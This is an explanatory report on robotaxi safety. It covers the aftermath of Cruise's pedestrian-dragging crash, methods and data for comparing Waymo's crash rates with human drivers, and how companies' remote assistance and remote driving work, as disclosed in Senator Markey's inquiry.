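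Cruise paused driverless operations in its other cities too, and on November 2 it filed a recall covering 950 driving systems. According to the recall notice, the defect was that a car could try to pull over after a collision when it should stay put. Cruise had developed an update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary on October 2. Before the recall, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and decided with another executive against grounding the fleet. The first impact may have been that rare, but the car's faulty response could recur after other collisions with a person low on the ground.

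According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its workforce. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid the pedestrian more than $8 million.

The official penalties were much smaller. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission settled that June for $112,500. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. In a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that November, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier.

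GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. In February 2025, Cruise confirmed that the passenger service would not return, and GM kept the technology for Super Cruise, the driver assistance system in its private cars.

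## Comparing robotaxi crash rates with human drivers

Comparing how often robotaxis and human drivers crash requires a crash rate for each on similar roads. A single crash, such as the one that ended Cruise's service, is not enough. Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage for a full comparison.

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Headlines such as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) highlighted the largest reduction.

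| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the counts can be calculated. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but treat the figure for human drivers as exact.

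The 95% figure is based on only three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo had reported 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles, and its June update gave 94% at 220 million. Both figures are also consistent with three crashes, so the percentage probably rose only because the cars drove more miles. If so, Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 21 over that distance.

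That count may be incomplete. Waymo requests a police report only when the federal crash report alleges a serious or fatal injury, and it counts the crash only if the police also recorded such an injury. A crash involving a human driver counts on the police record alone. If the police report has not arrived by the time Waymo publishes, it marks the crash as "unknown". Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction only to 90%.

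### From counts to a ratio

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded institute IIHS, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. It gives all the counts needed to work through the comparison.

1. They chose an outcome, namely crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.
2. They counted 64 such crashes in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles.
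3. For the human benchmark, they counted 901,525 vehicles in police-reported crashes in the same four urban areas. People drove 222 billion miles there, which gives 4.06 per million miles. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.
4. Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives a ratio of 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes.
5. With 64 crashes, chance can move the ratio by a factor of about 1.28 in either direction (e^(1.96/√64)), so the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40.

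Waymo's vehicles had 64 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 203, a difference that chance does not plausibly explain. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that the study compared a few dozen robotaxi crashes with millions of human ones. But the interval already accounts for the small number of Waymo crashes, and the human total is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty.

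A more common mistake is to confuse the rate of crashes with the rate of crashed vehicles. According to figures Waymo quotes, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Spread across 3.2 trillion miles of driving, that is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company reports each of its cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the crash rate of robotaxis relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

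In 2025, Scanlon, a Waymo researcher, and fourteen co-authors published the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which sets out how to avoid such mistakes. It recommends that researchers use the same outcomes, areas and units for automated vehicles and human drivers, deal openly with differences in crash reporting, and use crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if the starting point is 250,000 miles, but cuts it by only a quarter if the starting point is 750,000. Waymo reports that work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard.

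### Which crashes count

Robotaxi companies report bumps that most people would never mention to the police. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph.

Differences in crash reporting badly distorted early comparisons. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (2017), a paper led by Favarò, calculated one crash every 42,017 miles for California's test cars and about one every 500,000 miles for conventional cars, a twelvefold difference. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because California required a report of any test-car crash that caused damage, while most drivers don't report a scratched bumper.

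To judge whether each crash was reportable to police, Teoh and colleagues read the written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. At least two of the three authors had to agree. They judged 159 of 736 crashes, across all companies, to be reportable or possibly reportable, and counted the possible ones as reportable.

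The result depends on which crashes are counted. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, and the researchers excluded 308 of these. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than human drivers. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, 139 of the exclusions would have to be wrong, which seems unlikely even for a subjective method.

Teoh and colleagues may still have excluded too many crashes. The reports mentioned the police in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their count is cautious, but the last group had 577 crashes, so about 92 of those involved the police. Across all three groups, the police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. This does not prove an error, because police at the scene do not always file a crash report. Raising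 Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would leave its rate 64% below the human rate instead of 68%.

Tow-aways are a less objective sign of a serious crash than they seem, because robotaxi companies also tow cars that are hardly damaged. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint on the federal data, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow truck and 159 in which the other vehicle did. The automated car was usually standing still when the other vehicle hit it, so damage alone does not explain the difference. A company has to recover a driverless car that cannot resume its trip, whatever the damage. Airbag deployments are a better measure because they do not depend on how a company runs its fleet.

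### Crashes that nobody reported

NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report 32% of their injury crashes to the police, which means there are 100 actual crashes for every 68 reported. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes by 47%. This correction changes the calculated reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with human drivers, from 74% to 82%.

The correction for underreporting is a national estimate without a confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no estimate of underreporting for airbag crashes. Some of those crashes presumably go unreported too, which would make the human benchmark too low and understate Waymo's advantage.

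Waymo's injury count may also be incomplete. Waymo states on its page that it must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA, but the SGO has exempted some crashes with minor injuries since June 2025, and Waymo has driven more than half of its miles since then. It may still report these crashes, but outsiders cannot assume that it does. The exemption does not affect crashes in which an airbag deployed. These show the same 82% reduction as injury crashes, which suggests that the count omits few injuries.

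### Where the cars drive

Crash risk varies between streets within a city. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their citywide average is 2.8. A robotaxi service that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8, which weights the two areas by the service's own mileage. If the service has 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 7% higher than the citywide human average but 38% lower than the weighted human rate.

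Scanlon and colleagues built Waymo's benchmarks in 2024 from state records of police-reported crashes and mileage, counting only passenger vehicles and the types of road the robotaxis used. Waymo divides each area into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo drove there. IIHS used whole urban areas without weighting. Removing Waymo's 47% correction makes the two sets of benchmarks comparable. All rates in the table are injury crashes per million miles.

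| Area | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | The same, without the correction | IIHS's human rate, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 4.38 | Not studied |

The two methods agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. This is probably because IIHS's San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city during those years. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch.

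Waymo's method suits the question better, but the estimated reduction depends heavily on it. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its human benchmark. Against IIHS's rate, with the same correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 64%. Waymo's crash rates vary little between cities, so most of the difference between a 65% reduction in Los Angeles and a 90% reduction in San Francisco comes from the human crash rates used for comparison.

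Neither method adjusts for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the human benchmark is too low for them. Snow has little effect on the comparison because these cities get little of it. Rain could matter more if a service stops during a storm while people keep driving, since the human benchmark would include the storm's crashes.

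### Earlier studies and insurance claims

Waymo's figures continue a series of papers by its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered driving up to October 2023. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by mostly the same team, extended the method to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. Both appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

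Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against its robotaxis with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. The claims were made by other people for injuries or damaged property. Such claims reflect liability more closely than police reports do. Their number does not depend on NHTSA's reporting thresholds, but it does depend on whether people file claims and how companies settle them.

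| Study | Miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, earlier study | 3.8 million | 76% in property claims; no injury claims |
| Kusano and colleagues, earlier paper | 7.1 million | 80% in injury crashes; 55% in police-reported crashes |
| Swiss Re, later study | 25.3 million | 88% in property claims; 92% in injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% in police-reportable crashes (60% to 75%) |
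| Kusano and colleagues, later paper | 56.7 million | 85% in serious-injury crashes |

Jang and others cite the 80% figure for the earlier Kusano paper. The summary by Kusano and colleagues on Waymo's website gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.80 for human drivers, which would be an 85% reduction.

The paper on crash types is more informative than the totals. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes involving injured pedestrians. The newest data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a 48% reduction. A car can avoid an intersection crash by stopping at red lights and waiting for drivers who run them, but it has less control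 over whether a distracted driver hits it from behind.

### Other companies

Cruise's crash record is a reason not to apply Waymo's results to robotaxis in general. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, calculated crash rates in San Francisco using the mileage that companies had reported to California. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, including minor ones, fewer than human ride-hail drivers. Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its later commercial service, both well above the human rate.

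These rates came from about 1 million miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Waymo had roughly 14 crashes, so its true rate could have been anywhere from about 8 to 23 per million miles. Cruise's rate was so much higher that even this little driving was enough to distinguish it from Waymo's.

IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars and 10 involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The Zoox count covers cars with or without a safety driver. IIHS could not calculate crash rates because it had no suitable mileage data for either company. Tesla's crash reports have the same limitation.

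Publishing mileage would allow only a rough comparison with human drivers while a fleet is small. In the IIHS study, Waymo had two police-reportable crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin. Its crash rate there was 3% above the human rate, but the interval ran from 87% below to nearly four times the human rate. The estimate for San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes, was more precise. Its rate there was 35% below the human rate, with an interval from 4% to 58% below.

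Jang compares the types of crash that robotaxis and human drivers have, which does not require mileage data. He compares 828 crashes from all operators between 2021 and 2024, just over half of them involving driverless cars, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. He used a language model to sort the written accounts into crash types. The share of driverless-car crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes he counted. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

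The single-vehicle result is fairly solid, since the language model tended to overcount such crashes. The result for turning crashes is weaker because the federal data have no field for checking the model's classification. Neither result shows whether any company's vehicles crash less often than human drivers, since a company with an excellent mix of crash types could still have far too many crashes. Most of the driverless crashes involved Waymo vehicles, so the findings provide little evidence about Zoox or Tesla.

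### Empty cars, newer cars and drunk drivers

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, and an empty car has no passenger to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Crashes with empty cars caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Jang found that someone was injured in 66% of the more serious crashes with human drivers, 44% of those with occupied driverless cars and 14% of those with empty ones. He estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in injuries per crash between driverless and human-driven cars.

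Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to everyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction.

Per-mile crash rates include the miles robotaxis drive empty, but cities also care about crashes per passenger trip. If half of a robotaxi's miles were empty and each ride replaced a private car trip of the same length, Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million passenger-carrying miles. This would still be 64% below the human benchmark of 3.77, but a smaller reduction than the headline figure.

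Robotaxis are also newer than the average car, so some of the benefit might come from better brakes and crash-avoidance systems that ordinary new cars also have. Swiss Re tested this in its later study by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86% in property claims and 90% in injury claims, each only two percentage points lower than in the comparison with all cars, so the age of the cars explains very little of the benefit.

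The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people actually drive, not how well they could. It is the right benchmark for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced average traffic, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver would need a different one. Waymo says no public data cover crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Chen and Shladover found ride-hail data for San Francisco, but mostly for crashes of all severities, where differences in reporting matter most.

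### Deaths

None of these studies measures whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths. In the areas IIHS studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so the absence of fatal crashes in the study is weak evidence that robotaxis cause fewer deaths.

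At the same rate, human drivers would have about six vehicles in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A count of Waymo's fatal crashes would therefore start to be informative, but Waymo includes them in its serious-injury category and does not publish them separately. It says it does not have enough mileage for a statistically significant result and plans to add a fatal-crash category later. It also cites its own simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator, as do the replays of test drivers' takeovers.

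### Blame and involvement

Waymo's crash counts and the human benchmark both include every crash in which the vehicle made contact, whoever caused it. This avoids having to decide who was at fault, but the counts don't show how often the robotaxi was to blame. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

Rear-end crashes are easier to judge because it is usually clear which car hit the other. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at a rate 91% below that of human drivers, although this figure is based on only two crashes. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars at a rate 40% below the human rate, with an interval from 65% below to 3% above. Jang's result for all operators is similar. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another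 vehicle hit them.

Robotaxis could contribute to crashes they are not blamed for by braking so abruptly that following drivers cannot stop in time. The IIHS rates make this less of a concern, because robotaxis that braked this way should be hit from behind more often than other cars, and Waymo's apparently were not. Waymo's braking could still cause some of its rear-end crashes.

Judgements of blame also rely on accounts the companies write. Jang compared his language model's results from these accounts with the federal data on which parts of the vehicles touched. In the contact data, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. He attributes this to the way operators describe crashes. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they had the same kind of text, and nearly all the accounts IIHS read contained redactions.

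### Who did the studies

Most of the researchers on the Kusano papers work for Waymo, and Waymo employees co-wrote the Swiss Re studies. Peer review offers some protection against bias because reviewers can check the method, but they do not usually check the underlying records. Waymo's public data offers more protection, because anyone can use it to recalculate the rates or dispute the benchmark. The data includes mileage by area, the federal report number of each crash and the outcomes Waymo assigned to each crash.

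The IIHS study is the most useful check so far. Teoh and colleagues chose their own outcome, read the crash reports themselves and built a simpler benchmark, and they still found a large reduction. Their work is not wholly separate from Waymo's, however, because Teoh and Kidd wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo's researchers and the study relies on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. A false mileage figure would affect both the IIHS results and Waymo's own. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, restricts the finding to "a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues want companies to report standardised mileage by month and place, which would make the same study possible for every fleet.

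### A rate for the whole service

Waymo's crash rate measures the safety of its whole service, not only its driving software. The company also decides which streets to serve and when to stop for bad weather, maintains the cars and their sensors, and provides remote assistance. If a remote assistant's advice helps a car avoid a crash, that mile is counted the same as one the software drove without help. This is reasonable for passengers and cities, because they deal only with the whole service. But the same software might not do as well in a private car without that support.

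The crash rate also pools many software releases, so it can hide a worse one. Recent releases weigh heavily in the rate because Waymo drove about 37% of its total miles in the first half of 2026. Waymo argues that researchers commonly pool different versions of a safety technology, and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group. It relies on its safety case, rather than the pooled rate, to approve a new release.

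Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. Police records do not list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash, so including such cases for robotaxis alone would be unfair. But if robotaxis stop in odd places more often than people do, the comparison will leave out any crashes this causes among other drivers.

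## Remote assistance and remote driving: how they work, what they log and what companies disclose

Waymo's crash rate includes whatever its remote assistants contribute, so it can't be used to tell how much the cars depend on them. Records of the assistance itself could be used for that, but companies publish very few. Most of what outsiders know comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On February 3, 2026, he sent 14 questions to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Aurora, and all seven replied within two months. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Markey's staff published their findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They relied on the companies' letters and on follow-up questions, so the facts below are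 mostly the companies' own accounts.

### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The ADS cannot determine with confidence which lane they close, so it requests help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo writes that the ADS also requests help in ambiguous situations that it could confidently handle alone, so a request does not prove that the car was stuck. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as those for a worker to check whether the car is empty or clean. At Tesla, passengers can also call for help.

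Waymo's software assigns the request to an available assistant whom the company has certified for that type of question. She has not been watching the car, so she first has to take in the scene. She sees live video from the exterior cameras, which she can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected. By comparing the two, she may notice a cone that the ADS has missed. Zoox's assistants can also see the car's next planned action.

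Her answer can take several forms, which leave different amounts for the ADS to work out.

| Form of answer | Example | What the ADS still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The traffic light is dead and the car may proceed | When to enter the junction |
| Label | The cones close the right lane | Which lane to use and how to reach it |
| Lane request | Use the left lane | Whether and when to change lanes |
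| Proposed path | A route around the obstacle | Whether the route is clear, and how fast to drive it |

Motional's cars often do more before a person joins. The car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan. The worker approves the plan or replaces it, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's assistants can do more than provide information. They can permit a car to go outside the driving behaviour the company has approved in advance.

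The ADS compares the remote assistant's answer with its own view of the road and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one case Waymo describes, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room and then merged back into the road at the assistant's suggestion.

This check is well suited to a path proposed by an assistant, because the sensors can detect a cyclist regardless of who chose the route. It is much weaker when the assistant answers a question that the ADS could not resolve itself. If the ADS cannot determine which lane the cones close, and both lanes look empty, it has little basis for detecting a wrong answer. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

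Waymo writes that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. If no answer comes and the vehicle cannot resolve the matter, what happens next depends on the company and the place. Aurora requires its trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars remain stopped, and the company may send someone to the scene. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars may ask for confirmation at a dark traffic light and wait until they get it. When a power cut in San Francisco produced more requests than staff could promptly answer, some cars therefore stood at junctions. Even a car that can avoid collisions without remote help may need that help to stop blocking the road.

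### Driving a car from a distance

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that told Markey its staff sometimes drive cars remotely. It says they do this rarely, after every other intervention has failed, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. A worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla also checks the connection and the state of the car before accepting commands.

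Before taking direct control, a Tesla worker can try several more limited commands, including setting a new destination, restarting the car's systems and using a "nudge", which moves the car a short distance forward or backward at low speed. Tesla lists the nudge separately from direct control. Under SAE International's definitions, whether the two differ depends on whether the ADS or the worker performs the movement, which Tesla does not make clear in its letter.

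Waymo has a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained worker could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Telling a car to move at a set speed and steering angle is close to remote driving, even if the ADS executes the command. Waymo says that nobody can start driving its cars remotely, and that it has never used this tool outside training.

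The low speeds matter because a remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. If video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the worker, the worker takes one second to react, and the command takes 250 milliseconds to return, the vehicle receives the command 1.5 seconds after the camera recorded the scene.

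| Speed | Distance covered during the transmission delay | Distance covered before braking begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1.5 feet | 4.4 feet |
| 10 mph | 7.3 feet | 22 feet |
| 30 mph | 22 feet | 66 feet |

At 10 mph, the car would travel more than its own length before braking. Tesla's limit therefore makes a collision less severe but cannot prevent one with a nearby object that the worker notices late.

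Tesla's remote drivers have crashed at least twice, in July 2025 (the collision with the fence) and January 2026. Both crashes happened before Tesla's March 26, 2026, reply to Markey, who had asked for a description of every recorded crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla left that question out of its reply and wrote in general terms that other answers would reveal trade secrets. When Markey's staff published Tesla's speed limits on March 31, Tesla had not disclosed in its letter that cars had crashed under remote control, and NHTSA's public file still omitted the narratives.

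Two crashes are not enough to tell whether remote driving at Tesla is dangerous, because Tesla does not publish how often its workers take control or how far they drive. Two crashes in 20 takeovers would be a rate of one in ten, while two in 2,000 would be one in a thousand.

The other companies' replies to the question about crashes were also of limited use. Motional wrote that remote assistance had not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss. May Mobility referred Markey to NHTSA's public data, and Waymo claimed confidentiality. Aurora repeated that its workers only give advice, which does not answer the question, because bad advice could still lead to a crash.

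### What a session record should contain

A company that wants to use assistance records in a safety case needs more than a total. A useful record would contain the following fields.

| Field | Why it matters for a safety claim |
|---|---|
| Software release | It lets engineers see whether a new release asks more often or raises different questions. |
| Place and time | They reveal a junction that repeatedly confuses the ADS and allow a match with crash reports. |
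| Trigger | It separates a blocked lane from a passenger's call or a cleanliness check. |
| Whether the car was moving | A moving car has less time to recover from a wrong answer, while a stopped one may block traffic. |
| Delay in each direction | It establishes how old the worker's view was, and how old the answer was on arrival. |
| Question | Reviewers need it to judge whether the request was clear and the answer correct. |
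| Answer | A pattern of wrong answers points to a fault in the training or the tool. |
| Whether the ADS followed the answer | This tests the claim that the car rejects unsafe advice. |
| Outcome | It links the advice to a later stop, hard braking, a retrieval or a crash. |
| What would have happened without help | This separates help that the car needed from help that it merely received. |

The companies appear to keep many of these fields already. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car. May Mobility adds each assistant's proposals to the vehicle's log. After a session, it does not keep the raw data streamed to the assistant, but it records the assistants' screens, so a reviewer may still see what the assistant saw. Aurora begins recording when an assistant opens the assistance tool. Unless the truck logs the earlier part separately, the recording would omit the wait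 and any request that the truck resolved before an assistant joined.

The record also has to continue after the assistant responds. In the hypothetical trip around a delivery van, the taxi braked for the pedestrian 38 seconds after the assistant sent the path. A record that ended when the ADS accepted the path would show a successful session and omit the braking.

The last field requires a judgement. As Waymo argued to the commission, without expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain in all cases that the car needed the assistance it received. The car might have moved off by itself a second later. Engineers can simulate what it would have done, but this relies on the same assumptions about other road users as replaying a test driver's takeover. Reviewing a random sample of sessions would at least provide an estimate of how often cars needed help.

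Testing whether the ADS rejects unsafe advice is also difficult because careful assistants rarely give any. Suppose that assistants give 10,000 answers, of which 20 are unsafe, and the ADS rejects 17 of those. Its rejection rate is 17 out of 20, or 85%. If the company counts every session that ended without a crash as a success, it may report a figure close to 100%, which would not measure how well the ADS catches unsafe advice. To claim with 95% confidence that the ADS rejects at least 99% of unsafe answers, the company would need about 300 unsafe answers, all of them rejected. Collecting that many from normal operation would take a long time, so engineers have to supply unsafe advice deliberately in tests. Waymo tells Markey that it validates the rejection of unsafe paths with every software release, but it gives no results.

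### Delays, locations and licences

Markey also asked where the assistants work, whether they need a driver's licence and how long data take to travel between them and the cars. The table combines the letters with answers his staff obtained later.

| Company | Location of assistants | Licence | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
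| Motional | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Local | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Driver's licence | 333 milliseconds at worst |

These figures mix medians, ranges and worst cases, so they cannot be used to rank the companies. Markey's office still takes the variation as a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold. It also points out that Waymo's delay from abroad is two thirds longer than its domestic delay, and believes this undermines Waymo's argument that physical distance matters less than network quality. Waymo bases that argument on its two American centres, which are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Both observations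 can be true, because a connection across the Pacific may add time that a connection between two American states does not.

Network delay is a small part of the time a remote assistant takes to give advice. Waymo reports that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look and respond. A pedestrian walking at four feet per second covers 20 feet in five seconds. The extra fifth of a second for a round trip to a foreign centre adds less than a foot. The car therefore has to check the scene again before it acts, wherever the assistant is. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, and the 300-millisecond figure it cites is for remote driving.

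A connection that sometimes freezes is a greater concern than a slightly longer median delay, because if the video stops without warning, the assistant may describe a street that has since changed. Zoox writes that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the assistant's picture were out of date. That protects against a new obstacle in the path, but perhaps not against a change in a police officer's instructions or a temporary sign.

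About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. They must hold a driving licence that the Philippine authorities recognise, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve. American staff handle collisions and other complex events. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American driving test. A licence is a useful minimum check, but traffic rules also differ between American states, and a driving test does not show whether someone can interpret a strange scene from video within seconds. Waymo does not publish the results of its certification tests or its assistants' error rates, either of which would be better evidence of competence.

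In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and spent several days at one of its centres. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that its practices followed AVSC's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is some independent evidence about training and procedures, but it did not produce a public count of the assistants' wrong answers.

### Tired workers and hurried answers

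Working hours vary even more between companies than delays do. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's work seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's typically spend seven and a half hours at their workstations, with two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch. Waymo lets assistants log out when they are tired, and its software reassigns their work.

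Banerjee and colleagues inferred that California's test drivers became less alert. Remote assistants may not be affected in the same way, because they do not watch one uneventful drive for hours. They have difficulty instead because they join each scene without having seen what led to it. Rewinding the video helps, but it takes time, and the car may be blocking a lane while they watch.

Waymo and Motional measure how quickly their workers handle requests and whether they handle them correctly or successfully. Measuring speed is reasonable, but it can encourage an assistant to answer before understanding the scene. Records of both the time taken and the result of a later review would show whether faster answers are more often wrong.

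### What the number of workers can show

Waymo's February figures of about 70 workers on duty and 3,000 cars set an upper limit on how much of the fleet receives help at one moment. If each worker handles one session at a time, they can help at most 70 cars:

70 / 3,000 = 2.3%

The true share is probably lower, because some workers are waiting for a request and others are dealing with collisions or police. The limit is also a share of the whole fleet, including parked cars. If only half the cars were driving, the workers could be helping up to 4.7% of them.

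These figures are not enough to calculate the number of requests per mile. With seventy people on duty at all times, workers put in 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drive about four million miles. But the number of miles per session also depends on how long sessions last and what share of their time workers spend in them.

| Share of duty time spent in sessions | Miles per session if each lasts 10 seconds | Miles per session if each lasts 30 seconds |
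|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 |

The same 70 workers could therefore be handling anywhere from one session every mile to one every 57 miles. Waymo says sessions typically last only seconds, but this does not narrow the range much without a figure for how busy its workers are. The cars may also make further requests that they resolve before a worker answers.

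Cruise was more open about its figures. In November 2023, a month after the crash that ended its service, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. CNBC reported the same month that Cruise's cars relied on human help every four to five miles. Waymo's staffing is consistent with a similar rate or a much lower one. Waymo's better crash record doesn't show which is right, because a car that often receives remote help can still be safe.

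### The argument over publishing frequencies

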